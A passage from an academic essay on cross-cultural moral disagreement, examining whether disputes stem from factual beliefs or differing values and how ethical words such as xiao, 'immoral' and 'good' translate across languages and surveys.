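It is also unclear how far people in Bhubaneswar agreed with each other. Wainryb (2005), in *Moral Development in Culture*, discusses Usha Menon and Shweder's later study of Hindu women there. The women felt unappreciated and showed it by complaining loudly, dragging their feet and withholding advice. Menon and Shweder concluded that the women were upholding the moral order and only expressing displeasure with their families. Wainryb objects that Menon and Shweder never say what would count as real opposition. She reports that most of the girls and women in her research among the Druze, a religious community in the Middle East, called the demands of fathers and husbands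 unfair, although people in subordinate positions often also think they should give in. An anthropologist who recorded only what such women do would overestimate how much they agree with the rules.

### Experiments that change the belief

A better test is to change what people believe about an act and see whether they judge it differently. Wainryb did this in *Understanding Differences in Moral Judgments* (1991), using the term *informational assumptions* for beliefs about facts that bear on a moral judgement. She asked young people in the United States about acts such as a father spanking a son who keeps misbehaving. Those who thought spanking teaches children to behave tended to accept it, and those who thought it does not tended to condemn it. When she asked them to suppose the opposite, their judgements tended to change accordingly.

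Parents disagree about whether children need physical punishment to be raised properly. According to *Parenting beliefs and psychological distress*, about one in three parents in low- and middle-income countries believe they do. In a study of 2,254 caregivers of young children in Ghana, those who held this belief were more likely to use physical punishment.

Wainryb's experiment shows that a difference in belief can be enough to produce a difference in moral judgement. But her participants all lived in one country, and she chose acts that people often defend by their results. If a father spanks his son to teach him something, evidence about whether spanking works bears directly on whether he should do it. The experiment cannot show whether beliefs matter as much in disputes about honour, purity or who should obey whom.

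In *Moral Disagreement across Politics*, Womick, Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues argue that American liberals and conservatives both condemn acts because they seem to harm someone vulnerable, but have different victims in mind. In eight studies, they measured how vulnerable people thought four groups of targets were: the environment, marginalised people, the powerful and the divine. These beliefs helped to explain disagreements over issues including abortion, immigration, policing and sacrilege, and also predicted behaviour such as giving to charity. Liberals tended to see some groups as very vulnerable and others as nearly invulnerable, while conservatives saw people as more alike. The team also reports that changing these beliefs in experiments changed people's moral judgements.

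This fits Turiel's reading of the widow's meal, since a dead husband's spirit may be a victim that people in Hyde Park don't believe in. Womick and his team warn, though, that all their participants lived in the United States, that most of their samples did not represent even that country, and that nobody knows whether the results hold across cultures.

Their definition of harm is also a problem. In their theory, harm means victimization or mistreatment, and people perceive it by intuition. They mention a chief executive who posted a photograph of himself crying after laying off two employees. His critics and sympathisers could agree about how sad he was and still disagree about whether he was a victim, because calling someone a victim partly means saying that he deserves concern. If so, the measure already contains some of the moral disagreement it is supposed to explain, which was also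 the problem with Ragsdale's account of abortion.

The same question comes up with a story about consensual incest between adults, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt designed to contain no harm. Many readers perceive some harm anyway. On what psychologists call the rationalist view, they condemn the act because they see harm in it, so their beliefs about the world help to cause the judgement. On the intuitionist view, they condemn it automatically and find the harm afterwards to justify the judgement. Womick and his team agree with the rationalists that perceived harm produces the judgement, but they think people perceive the harm by intuition rather than by reasoning.

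In *Intuitions or Informational Assumptions*, Rampy (2015) tested the two views against each other in two experiments. In the first, liberals and conservatives filled in a questionnaire about which considerations matter morally, while imagining that they were in the United States, in Iran or in no particular country. In the second, they read about an American, Iranian or fictional government violating a minority's rights. The judgements did not differ significantly between countries in either experiment, and Rampy counts both results in favour of the intuitionists.

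But a rationalist could have expected the second result. Someone who thinks governments must not persecute minorities has no reason to judge Iran and Kasbara differently, because the name of the country does not change what the government did. To separate the two views, the experiment would have to change a fact that matters to one of them, such as whether the minority was planning a massacre. The first experiment has a similar weakness, because imagining oneself in Iran may not change any belief on which the answers depend. An experiment may also find no significant difference because the effect was too small for it to detect.

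### Disagreements that may survive the facts

Brandt, an American philosopher, did fieldwork among the Hopi of Arizona for *Hopi Ethics* (1954). With Duncker's thesis in mind, he looked for a moral disagreement that facts could not explain. He found that Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that few lived long. One informant told him that the birds sometimes got tired and died, and that nobody objected. Most white Americans of the time would have called this cruel. Brandt asked whether the Hopi thought that animals feel no pain or are compensated in an afterlife, and found neither belief. If anything, the Hopi saw animals as closer to human beings than white Americans did. He concluded that the two groups had the same beliefs about the birds but valued their suffering differently.

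Michele Moody-Adams criticised this conclusion in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997). She argued that it is very hard to establish that two groups understand an act the same way, because its meaning depends on a whole way of life rather than on the few beliefs an outsider thinks to ask about. She also doubted that a few informants can speak for a people. White Americans did not have a single view either, since many hunted for sport and their children pulled the wings off flies.

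Her first point is a strong objection to the claim that Brandt had proved his case, but pressing it too far makes Duncker's thesis impossible to test. However many beliefs two groups share, a critic can always suggest that some undiscovered difference in belief explains their remaining moral disagreement. Brandt looked for the beliefs most likely to explain the Hopi attitude and did not find them. That is some evidence for a difference in values, though it comes from one observer and one community.

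John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich offer a better-documented case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral disagreement, they rely on research by the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett into why certain kinds of violence are more common among white people in the American South than in the North. Cohen and Nisbett traced the difference to a "culture of honor", which allows a man to respond harshly even to a small insult. Many settlers in the South came from herding regions such as parts of Scotland. Thieves can drive off a herd in a night, so a herdsman was safer if people knew he would retaliate.

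In one of their experiments at the University of Michigan, a stranger bumped into male students in a corridor and insulted them. Levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, rose by 79% in the insulted southerners and by 33% in the insulted northerners. Among students who were not insulted, they rose by 42% in southerners and 39% in northerners. These numbers measure how upset the men were, not what they thought was right. In another study, which comes closer to moral judgement, they sent employers around the country letters from an invented job applicant who admitted to a crime. In one version he had killed a man who taunted him about sleeping with his fiancée. Southern and western employers answered this letter more sympathetically than northern ones did, but not the version in which he had stolen cars.

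Doris and his colleagues think this disagreement would probably persist under ideal conditions, because northerners and southerners don't seem to differ about any relevant fact. A defender of Duncker could reply that southerners might believe a man who lets an insult pass will suffer more of them, and that they may be right about the places where they live. Another reply comes from the philosopher David Brink, who counts a failure to reflect systematically on one's moral beliefs as a shortcoming, like ignorance or bias. The participants in these studies hadn't spent months testing their views on honour against the rest of their moral beliefs, so nobody can be confident that the difference would survive such reflection. Doris and his colleagues accept that their conclusion is tentative.

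The case from the widest range of societies concerns how people judge accidental offences. In *Small-Scale Societies Exhibit Fundamental Variation in the Role of Intentions in Moral Judgment* (2016), H. Clark Barrett and colleagues presented short stories to 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or farmers, and the others were Los Angeles and a village in Ukraine. In the stories, someone took another person's property, hit someone, poisoned a water supply or broke a food taboo, either on purpose or by accident. People in every society gave intentions some weight, but they differed greatly in how much and for which offences. Intentions mattered most in the two Western societies and much less on the Fijian island of Yasawa and among the Himba of Namibia.

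This seems to be the evidence Duncker's opponents need, because participants learn from the stories whether the person meant to do it, so those who give an accident and a deliberate act the same rating cannot be missing that fact. However, *Weighing Outcome vs. Intent Across Societies* suggests that the difference comes from local beliefs about "what makes people tick". Many people with roots in western Europe think that mental states cause behaviour, so they judge what kind of act it was by the person's state of mind. In some Pacific societies, people hold that nobody can or should guess what another person is thinking, a view anthropologists call opacity of mind. In an experiment on Yasawa, islanders normally condemned accidents more harshly than failed attempts to do harm, but they did the opposite when researchers asked them to think about thoughts before judging the stories.

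Beliefs of this kind are hard to classify, because "nobody can know what another person intends" is a claim about facts, while "nobody should guess" is a rule. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, add that the weight people give to intentions also varies within a single society, depending on whether they are judging wrongness, blame or punishment, and on whether the offender is a relative or a stranger. Many legal systems have strict liability offences, where a court can convict someone who meant no harm. A shopkeeper who unknowingly sells bad meat may therefore pay a fine even in a country where almost everyone thinks accidents deserve forgiveness. So the variation that Barrett and his colleagues found may partly reflect differences in what people thought the question was for.

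Brian Leiter finds fundamental moral disagreement among moral philosophers, who know one another's arguments and have spent years on the same questions. Utilitarians, who judge acts by the welfare they produce, still disagree with followers of Kant, who think some acts are wrong whatever good they do. Learning more facts about the consequences will not settle this, because they disagree about how much consequences matter. Derek Parfit had already suggested in 1984 that people have studied ethics free of religion for only a short time, so it is too early to conclude that they will never agree. That gives some reason to hope for agreement, but the present disagreement is still not about facts.

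### Shared goods and different weights

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse looked for cultures that reverse basic values, for example by praising cowardice or despising people who look after their children. Such reversals would occur if cultures disagreed about basic values at random. The researchers searched ethnographic records from 60 societies around the world for passages that evaluate any of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property. Of the 962 evaluations they found, 961 were positive. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where people could admire a man for stealing openly because it showed that he feared no one.

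These results count against the idea that morality varies without limit, as does other evidence listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral relativism. For example, versions of the Golden Rule appear in Confucian and Buddhist texts as well as Western ones, and many otherwise different societies prohibit lying, stealing and killing. Sissela Bok and Michael Walzer have each proposed that all societies share a minimal morality.

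The method has limits, though. The seven behaviours come from the researchers' own theory that morality consists of ways to cooperate, so the study did not look for other values, such as letting a sick person decide for himself. The passages also record only what ethnographers noticed and chose to write down. A people that respects property within the group may still admire stealing cattle from its neighbours.

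Above all, counting positive evaluations cannot show how much weight each good has. Seven goods can be ranked in 5,040 orders of importance, and all of them are compatible with a record in which all seven are always praised. The daughter and the doctor both think it is good to help one's relatives and to keep people's trust, so they would look identical in such a survey but still disagree about whether to tell him.

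People can also approve of the same virtue but have different ideas of what it is, as the encyclopedia's entry illustrates with courage. If courage means facing a difficulty for the sake of something good, then almost everyone values it, but warriors and pacifists will call very different acts courageous. If it means facing death in battle, warriors and pacifists can agree about which acts are courageous, but pacifists may not value those acts.

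Wainryb and Recchia's *Moral Lives Across Cultures* reviews a study in which Chinese and American adolescents and adults judged lies told out of modesty, a case where modesty conflicts with honesty. The Chinese participants judged these lies more favourably, as one would expect if they gave modesty more weight against honesty. But within each country, participants who scored higher on a measure of collectivism also approved of the lies more. In a pooled analysis of other studies, the differences between "individualistic" and "collectivistic" societies were neither large nor systematic. Wainryb and Recchia conclude that people everywhere care about both autonomy and obligations to others, and that which one they put first depends on the situation. For instance, four-year-olds in Hong Kong think that some matters are their own business and not their parents'.

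Cultures may differ less in which goods they recognise than in which they put first when goods conflict. That would still be a moral difference, because two people can accept the same list of goods and agree about every consequence of an act, yet reach opposite conclusions if one cares more about honesty and the other more about peace in the family.

### When values shape beliefs

Moral judgements can also influence beliefs about facts. In *What Dilemma?* (2013), Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto found that the more people thought an act was wrong in itself, the less good and the more harm they expected it to do. In their last experiment, participants read an essay arguing either that capital punishment is inherently right or that it is inherently wrong. The essays contained no information about its effects, but reading them changed participants' beliefs about its harms and benefits.

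This matters most for studies that only measure beliefs and judgements side by side. The caregivers in Ghana may punish children because they believe it works, or they may believe it works because they grew up thinking that good parents punish. A mother who has spanked her children for years also has a reason to hope that it did them good. The encyclopedia's entry on moral disagreement mentions such self-interest as one possible reason people disagree more about ethics than about most sciences. Wainryb and Recchia report that children also judge harm and injustice differently depending on whether they were the victim or the perpetrator.

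Wainryb's spanking experiment avoids part of this problem, because she told people what to suppose and then observed how their judgements changed. But it does not show where their original beliefs came from. If people's values produced a belief, they may soon replace it with another when it is corrected, and keep the same judgement. To test this, researchers would have to give people convincing evidence on a subject they care about, then check their beliefs and judgements some months later. People who had changed both probably had a dispute about facts, while those who had dropped the belief but kept the judgement either never relied on that belief or had found a new reason.

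### Why no single figure exists

Even if we knew exactly what everyone believes and values, we could not give a single percentage for how much of their disagreement comes from beliefs about facts. Suppose the patient's wife, unlike her daughter, disagrees with the doctor about both the facts and the values. The doctor puts the chance that the news would harm the patient at 2% and values that harm at −20. The wife puts the chance at 30% and values the harm at −200. Both value telling him at 10 if it does no harm. The table shows the score for telling him under each combination of belief and value, where silence scores 0.

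| | Doctor's value for harm (−20) | Wife's value for harm (−200) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's belief (2%) | 9.4 | 5.8 |
| Wife's belief (30%) | 1 | −53 |

The gap between the doctor's 9.4 and the wife's −53 is 62.4 points. If the wife first adopts the doctor's belief, her score rises to 5.8, which closes 58.8 points of the gap, so beliefs seem to account for 94% of it. If she first adopts his values, her score rises to 1, and adopting his belief then closes only the remaining 8.4 points, so beliefs seem to account for 13%. Neither order is more correct. A statistician could average the two percentages and report 54%, but that figure would reflect a convention rather than a fact about the family. Either change alone is also enough to make her favour telling him, so one could attribute the whole dispute to either difference.

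The ambiguity arises because the sum multiplies probabilities by values. How much the likelihood of a harm matters to someone depends on how bad they think the harm would be, and vice versa. Any overall figure for two cultures would contain this ambiguity in every dispute it covers.

A researcher would also have to decide what to count. Nobody has a complete list of the moral disagreements between any two cultures, and a list of medical decisions would give a different answer from a list of insults and duels. It is also unclear whether beliefs about the soul count as beliefs about facts. Turiel, Killen and Helwig can reasonably say they do, because such beliefs concern what exists. But no experiment will settle what happens to a father's soul after a haircut, and tracing a dispute to such a belief does not show how the dispute could end.

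The encyclopedia's entry on moral disagreement gives another reason to distrust estimates. To find out which disagreements are fundamental, one has to know which ones come from a shortcoming in the people who disagree. Ignorance and bias clearly count, but philosophers still dispute whether strong emotion does and how much reflection is enough. Whether one puts the southern employers' sympathy down to anger on the applicant's behalf may depend on whether one thinks such anger distorts judgment or can help a person see an injustice.

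Beliefs about consequences could account for most of the disagreement over spanking and the haircut. They explain less of the argument about the widow's fish, because the offence to her husband's spirit depends on what she owes him. In the cases of the Hopi birds and the southern insults, researchers looked for a difference in belief and did not find one large enough to explain the disagreement. This makes a difference in values more likely but does not prove it.

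## Value words that differ between languages and traditions

A researcher comparing what two peoples value usually has to match the value words of one language with those of the other. Brandt could describe the Hopi children's game with the birds and ask whether anyone objected to it. Asking whether the game was cruel would have been riskier, because another language may have no word that applies to the same acts as "cruel" and expresses the same condemnation.

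According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, moral philosophers have been interested since the middle of the twentieth century in how thick concepts such as "cruel" combine description with evaluation. They disagree about whether the description can be separated from the evaluation, and the answer affects how an outsider could learn another people's value words.

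### Separating description from evaluation

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare, author of *The Language of Morals* (1952), thought that what a value word describes could be separated from the praise it expresses. On his view, "courageous" describes someone as facing danger for a goal and also commends them for it. We could invent a second word with the same description but no praise. A woman who thinks soldiers are fools could then apply the new word to exactly the people her neighbours call courageous.

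Simon Blackburn, an expressivist, also separates description from attitude, and points out that speakers often convey the attitude by their tone. One person can call a man fat with contempt and another with affection, though both describe him the same way.

John McDowell replied in 1981 that if the descriptive and evaluative parts of a value word were separable, an outsider could learn which acts the word covers without understanding why anyone cares about them, which he doubted. Suppose a learner decides that "cruel" means "causing a lot of pain". He will wrongly call dentists cruel, and he will miss the man who promises to visit a lonely friend and, for his own amusement, lets her wait all evening. He can amend his definition, but he will still misjudge new cases. Native speakers can apply the word without a definition because they understand what is bad about cruelty.

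Blackburn answered with the example of jokes. The things people find funny may have nothing in common except that they make people laugh, yet we don't need to suppose that funniness is a further fact about the world. This is a good defence of expressivism, but the outsider still can't use a list of features to predict what will amuse people, and has to learn how they react.

Bernard Williams took a position between these two in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). He agreed with McDowell that an outsider has to grasp the point of a thick concept to follow its use, but he thought the outsider could do this in imagination, without adopting the values behind the concept. An atheist, for example, can learn to tell which remarks believers will find blasphemous, including remarks nobody has made before.

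If Hare is right, the doctor in the diagnosis case could learn the word "unfilial" from a dictionary entry that listed the relevant acts and noted that speakers condemn them. If McDowell or Williams is right, she would have to learn what the family cares about before she could apply the word to a new case. On Williams's view, she could also understand the word perfectly and still reject the judgement it expresses. She may then prefer not to use it, because even saying "it isn't unfilial to tell him" suggests that she accepts filial piety as the standard.

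### What filial piety asks of a daughter

The Victorian missionary James Legge helped to establish "filial piety" as the English translation of the Chinese word *xiao*. Henry Rosemont and Roger Ames chose "family reverence" for their 2009 version of the *Classic of Filial Piety*, partly because they thought the religious associations of "piety" were misleading. Other readers take *xiao* to mean obedience, or looking after one's parents in old age. Each reading has some support in the *Analects*, the collection of sayings attributed to Confucius.

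| Reading of *xiao* | Support in the *Analects* | What it suggests if a father has incurable cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Looking after parents | People of the time called a son *xiao* if he fed his parents | Keep him calm and eating, and say nothing if the news would make him give up |
| Obedience | When a nobleman asked about *xiao*, Confucius replied, "Do not disobey" | Follow his instructions, if he has given any |
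| Reverence | Confucius objected that people feed dogs and horses too, so a son who feeds his parents must also revere them | Treat him as the head of the family, who would normally hear such news |

Obedience is the weakest of the three readings of *xiao* in these texts. Confucius later explained to a disciple that by "not disobeying" he meant serving one's parents according to ritual, while they are alive and after they die. In the *Classic of Filial Piety*, he rejects the idea that a son is *xiao* merely because he follows his father's orders and says a son must argue with a father who is about to do wrong.

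A story in the *Mencius*, another Confucian classic, is more directly relevant to the diagnosis case. Zengzi, a disciple famous for his filial piety, always served his father meat and wine. Before clearing the table he asked who should have the leftovers, and if his father asked whether there was any food left, he always said yes. When Zengzi grew old, his own son also served him meat and wine but never asked about the leftovers. If Zengzi asked whether there was any left, the son said no, so that he could serve the leftovers to Zengzi again. Mencius comments that the son looked after his father's mouth and body, while Zengzi looked after his father's will.

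The daughter who hides a diagnosis so that her father will keep eating is a little like Zengzi's son, who also misled his father to keep him fed. By this standard, she ought to find out what her father wants. The story doesn't show that she must be honest, since Zengzi seems to have told his own father there was food left whether or not there was. But it gives the doctor an argument from the family's own tradition for asking the patient what he wants.

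A translator's choice can therefore influence a practical judgement, even though every translation makes *xiao* sound desirable. A doctor who has learned that *xiao* means obedience may be puzzled that a dutiful daughter would keep a secret from her father, while a doctor who has learned that it means looking after one's parents will expect her to do so.

### Essentially contested concepts

The Scottish philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that people can keep disputing the proper use of some words without anyone being confused. He called these words *essentially contested concepts*, and his examples included art, democracy and social justice. People use such a concept to praise an achievement that has several parts, which they weigh differently. The concept is also open to revision when circumstances change, and each side knows that others dispute its use of the word.

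Gallie illustrated this with an invented sport in which one team relies on speed in its bowling, another on accuracy and another on spin. Each team's supporters say their side plays the game as it should be played, and they keep trying to convert the rest.

This could also describe people who use one word for two different things. To rule that out, Gallie added that all sides must accept the authority of the same original example, and that their competition must help to sustain or develop its achievement. *Xiao* fits well, because people who disagree about what it requires can all appeal to Zengzi and argue about how best to follow him.

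Gallie's account applies less easily between traditions. The doctor may have learned what a patient's good is from cases where patients took charge of their own treatment, while the daughter may have learned it from watching her mother nurse her grandmother. If they recognise no common example, Gallie gives no reason to think they are contesting the same concept.

Even where Gallie's account fits, it leaves open why anyone should keep arguing if no side can prove its case. He answered that an argument can give one person a good reason to change sides without compelling everyone else to. The daughter might reconsider after hearing the story of Zengzi, while her brother, who knows it just as well, does not.

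### Courage, goodness and well-being

Philippa Foot argued in the 1950s that a value word cannot apply to just anything. She was arguing against emotivists, who held that moral judgements mainly express feelings. On their view, someone could call anything good without misusing the word. Foot began with "rude". Rude behaviour causes offence by showing a lack of respect, so anyone who calls an act rude must be able to connect it with disrespect. Similarly, a man cannot be good just because he clasps and unclasps his hands, unless some background gives this a point.

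The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral relativism presents an argument against deep moral disagreement, in which limits on what can count as courage also limit how far people can disagree about it. The reply is that if courage is defined broadly, warriors and pacifists both admire it but praise different conduct. If it is defined narrowly, they agree about which conduct is courageous but may not both admire it. Foot later conceded part of this reply.

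Her defenders can say that human nature leads everyone to value courage within fairly narrow limits. That may be true, but it is a claim about human beings, so it needs evidence from many societies, and nobody can establish it from the meaning of the word. Translation also guarantees some of the agreement, because no competent translator would use "courage" for a word that a people used to praise men who clasp their hands.

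The same dilemma arises for "good". Hare thought that calling something good means commending it, whatever it is. If so, people in every society can have the concept, but sharing it does not bring them closer to agreement about what to do. If "good" instead has enough content to settle how people should act, many societies probably don't use that concept.

Well-being is the part of the good that matters most in the diagnosis case. Broadly defined, it is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. The doctor and the daughter could both accept this definition and still disagree about whether to tell him. Many psychologists prefer a narrower definition because they need something to measure. The American psychologist Ed Diener defined subjective well-being by satisfaction with life, frequent pleasant emotions and few unpleasant ones. Researchers often use life satisfaction alone, which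 lets them compare two lives or two countries by a number. But life satisfaction may not be what everybody wants most.

### How much happiness people consider ideal

*Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* (Krys, Kostoula and colleagues, 2024) draws on two surveys of ideal life satisfaction, one of 7,167 people in 41 countries and the other of 12,819 people in 49 countries. "WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. In the second survey, 97% gave an ideal of at least "a little happy", but only about 15% chose the maximum. About a quarter were below the top of the scale but did not want to be happier.

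According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Scientists Look Beyond the WEIRD World of Happiness*, over 80% of participants in Germany and Iceland put the ideal level of happiness above "very happy", while 70% of those in Bhutan, Ghana, Nigeria, Japan and Pakistan put it below. Krys and colleagues found that WEIRD countries had higher ideals even after accounting for people's actual satisfaction. The partial correlation was 0.51, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

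The wording of the question makes this result harder to interpret. Participants rated how well statements about life satisfaction would describe "the ideal or perfect person", not how happy they themselves would like to be. One statement in Diener's scale is that the person would change almost nothing if they could live their life over. Krys and colleagues note that Japanese culture values constant self-improvement. A Japanese participant might therefore think a perfect person would always find something to change, yet still want a very happy life for themselves.

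People in some countries choose the ends of a scale more readily than people in others, which may also have distorted the results. Krys and colleagues reply that extreme answers are more common in less developed countries, where the ideals were low or middling. Choosing extreme answers would tend to raise averages that are already above the midpoint, so it probably hid some of the difference between countries rather than creating it.

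The cause of the difference is less clear. Krys and colleagues suggest that the ideal grew up in north-western Europe because a mild climate and fewer diseases left people free to pursue happiness. A 2018 study by Matthew Hornsey, Paul Bain and others links the difference to beliefs about contradiction and change. The Association for Psychological Science reports that, in the study's first sample of 2,392 people, ideals were lower in China, Hong Kong, India and Japan than in Australia, Chile, Peru, Russia and the United States. The researchers called the first group holistic, meaning that their traditions see life as a changing mixture of opposites. In a second sample of 6,874 people in 27 countries, the Philippines and Indonesia, which are collectivist but not holistic, had the third and fourth highest ideals. This counts against an explanation based on Western wealth and climate, though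 two countries are too few to rule it out.

The choice of definition also affects which societies seem to be doing well. *Personal Life Satisfaction as a Measure of Societal Happiness* (Krys and others, 2020), a study of about fifty countries, confirmed that more individualistic countries report more personal life satisfaction. Measures of happiness built around collectivist themes generally showed no significant link with individualism. A family that cares most about harmony could object to the evidence on telling patients their diagnosis for a similar reason. A general quality-of-life score may show that the patient is no worse off but miss the strain between him and his children.

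### Calling something immoral

Even words that seem only to express a verdict, such as "immoral", can describe different behaviour in different cultures. For *Immorality East and West* (2015), Buchtel, Guan and colleagues asked 609 students in Canada, Australia, Hong Kong, Beijing and Shanghai to give examples of immoral behaviour. Killing was among the most common answers in Canada and Australia, but Chinese students almost never mentioned it. Many in mainland China mentioned uncivil behaviour, such as spitting in the street.

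The team then gave 26 of these behaviours to 480 other students, who labelled each one "immoral", "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word" or "not wrong at all". Among the Beijing students, 70% called spitting in the street immoral, compared with 11% of the Canadians and Australians. Only 42% of the Beijing students called killing a person immoral, compared with 81% of the other group.

The other 58% of Beijing students all said that killing was wrong but that "immoral" was not the best word for it, so the result does not show that they think spitting is worse than murder. Buchtel and colleagues suggest that these students see killing as a matter for the law and too extreme to describe with a word about character. They connect this with the Confucian emphasis on cultivating character through courteous behaviour.

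In a third study, 128 Americans and 315 mainland Chinese also rated how harmful and how uncivilised each behaviour was. The share of Americans who called a behaviour immoral had a correlation of 0.92 with its harmfulness and 0.75 with its incivility. Among the Chinese participants, the correlations were 0.27 with harmfulness and 0.83 with incivility. The two groups largely agreed about which behaviours were harmful, with a correlation of 0.80, but differed much more about which ones to call "immoral".

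Students in Hong Kong answered in Chinese, with the same word for "immoral" as students in Beijing, but their answers fell between the Beijing and Western ones. Buchtel and colleagues take this as evidence that people's ideas of morality differ and that translation alone does not produce the result. The choice of word indeed cannot explain everything, but the same word could still mean something slightly different in the two cities, just as "pants" has different meanings in Britain and the United States.

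Mongolian had no equivalent of "morality" until the beginning of the Soviet period, when translators coined *yos surtakhuun* (Berniūnas, 2019, *Mongolian yos surtakhuun and WEIRD "morality"*). *Yos* covers custom, rules and the proper Mongolian way of doing things, while *surtakhuun* means roughly "those things that have been taught". Berniūnas asked 95 Mongolians, most of them university students, to list examples of moral or immoral behaviour. Of the 46 who listed moral behaviour, 41% mentioned respect. Of the 49 who listed immoral behaviour, 33% mentioned disrespect, and only two mentioned killing. In an earlier American study with the same method, 82% of 60 participants mentioned killing.

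Berniūnas concludes that Mongolians do not typically connect their word with harm or fairness. This seems too strong, because in his own lists lying came up in 16% of the answers about immoral behaviour and stealing in 12%, and violence and cheating also appeared. He suggests that Mongolians may see lying as a form of disrespect, but he bases this on a remark by a Mongolian acquaintance. The lists were also short, with about three items each, and came at the end of a longer questionnaire.

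An earlier study by Berniūnas, Dranseika and Sousa, *Are there different moral domains*, avoided the Mongolian word for morality. It examined whether Mongolians thought acts were wrong everywhere and regardless of what an authority said about them. Participants treated offences in all five of Jonathan Haidt's categories (harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity) as moral in this sense. So people can care about harm in the way that Western psychologists call moral, even if their word for morality does not bring harm to mind.

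### A word for "good" in every language

The linguists Anna Wierzbicka and Cliff Goddard hold that every language has exact equivalents for about 65 meanings, including GOOD and BAD, that cannot be defined in simpler terms. As Berniūnas notes, Wierzbicka also points out that many languages have no word for "morality", or even for "right" and "wrong". Her claim about GOOD and BAD is therefore compatible with his findings and Buchtel's. On her view, people everywhere can say that killing is bad, but some may not have a word that puts it in the same category as lying.

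Wierzbicka and Goddard explain complex words by paraphrasing them in these simple meanings. A rough paraphrase of *xiao* in their style might be: "My father and mother did many good things for me when I was small. Because of this, I want to do good things for them. If I don't do this, it is very bad." It would help a foreigner understand the word, but she could not work out from it whether hiding a diagnosis counts as one of the good things. McDowell would expect any such paraphrase to leave cases like this open, however long it was.

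Their evidence comes from detailed work on a few dozen of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, so the claim about every language is an extrapolation. Even if it is true, it shows only that people everywhere can commend things. People call knives, harvests and sons good for very different qualities. Finding the word in a dictionary does not explain what makes one speaker's "good" mean the same as another's.

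Two communities might also share the word "good" but have different acts to apply it to. David Velleman, a contemporary defender of moral relativism, argues from ethnography and history that communities construct different *action types*, the kinds of thing a person can do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his argument, people who live together need to make sense of one another, so they act in ways that others will recognise. Their reasons for acting come from this need and therefore always depend on a community's perspective. Velleman concludes that two communities with different action types do not strictly disagree, because they have no common set of acts to disagree about, and that each morality is valid only locally.

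In a hypothetical town where doctors have always given test results to the family and nobody expects anything else, a daughter who hears her father's diagnosis receives it on the family's behalf. A visiting doctor might accuse her of withholding information, but there is no such act as withholding a diagnosis from a patient in that town, because it has no practice of giving diagnoses to patients.

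Velleman's account is plausible for communities that know nothing of each other, but less so once they are in contact. The families in Jiangsu knew exactly what the doctors wanted them to do, and some refused. They had learned a new type of act well enough to disagree about it. It is also doubtful that reasons depend on which types of act a community recognizes. Women had good reason to object to sexual harassment before the phrase came into use in the 1970s. Velleman could reply that they understood it as an insult or an abuse of power, which were familiar types of act. But if such familiar descriptions are enough, two communities can more easily find an act they can both describe, and so disagree about it.

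### Testing whether a question means the same thing

Researchers who survey several countries usually have one translator put the questions into the new language and another translate them back, then compare the result with the original. Buchtel and colleagues did this and also consulted 47 bilingual students in Hong Kong. When they asked 16 of the students for the Chinese word for "immoral", 15 gave the word used in the study. The other 31 all chose it over a word closer to "evil". Yet people in Beijing used the Chinese word very differently from how people in Vancouver used "immoral". Bilingual speakers can identify the nearest word in the other language, but its meaning may still differ. Berniūnas advises researchers who study morality across cultures not to trust dictionaries.

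For questions with a numerical scale, statisticians can test equivalence more exactly. Suppose that a person's answer depends on their attitude in this way:

answer = starting point + slope × attitude

If English speakers rate the statement "It is good to protect a sick parent from bad news" with a starting point of 1 and a slope of 1, someone whose attitude has a strength of 5 will answer 6. If the translated statement sounds milder, people may agree with it more readily, and the starting point may be 3. Someone with the same attitude will then answer 8, and the two countries will seem to differ when they don't.

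To detect this, researchers ask several questions about the same attitude. They check whether the questions group together in the same way in both languages (*configural invariance*), whether the answer to each question rises by the same amount as the attitude gets stronger (*metric invariance*), and whether people with the same attitude give the same answer on average (*scalar invariance*). They can safely compare two countries' averages only if all three hold, at least approximately. If one translated question out of five is too mild, people will agree with it more than their answers to the other four predict, and researchers can drop it.

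But if all five translations are too mild by two points, the answers will look the same as if people in the second country had an attitude two points stronger. No test on these answers alone can tell the two explanations apart. Such a shared error could easily happen with value words, because all five questions may contain the same translation of "good".

One way round the problem is to ask everyone to rate the same invented people as well as themselves. Gary King, Christopher Murray and colleagues did this in a 2004 study of how much say people feel they have in government. Chinese respondents rated themselves higher than Mexican respondents did. Both groups also rated short descriptions of people with more or less political influence. When the researchers used these ratings to correct for how each group used the scale, the Mexican respondents had the higher ratings.

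A similar survey about a patient's good could describe a man who dies calmly without knowing what is wrong with him, and another who knows and spends a sad month putting his affairs in order. If respondents in two countries rated these lives differently, they might be using the scale differently or disagreeing about which life is better. The correction works only if everyone understands the descriptions the same way. Duncker would point out that one reader may see the first man as lovingly protected, while another sees him as deceived by everyone he trusts.

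## What makes different speakers' words for "good" mean the same thing

Even a survey that corrects for how people use a scale relies on them meaning the same thing by "good". R. M. Hare's classic example in *The Language of Morals* shows why this is hard to establish. A missionary lands on an island of cannibals with a grammar book that gives their word for "good". By coincidence, the word is "good", and the islanders use it as he does, as their most general word of praise. But he applies it to people who are meek and gentle, while they apply it to people who are bold and burly and collect more scalps than average.

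If a missionary says that a good man doesn't collect scalps and an islander says that he does, they seem to disagree, and Hare thought they really do. If "good" simply meant "meek" to one and "fierce" to the other, both could be right, and their argument would be as empty as one between an American and an Englishman who mean different games by "football".

The story is puzzling because three plausible claims cannot all be true of it:

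- The missionary and the islanders disagree about what is good.
- People disagree about what is good only if they mean the same thing by "good".
- What people mean by "good" depends on which things they apply it to.

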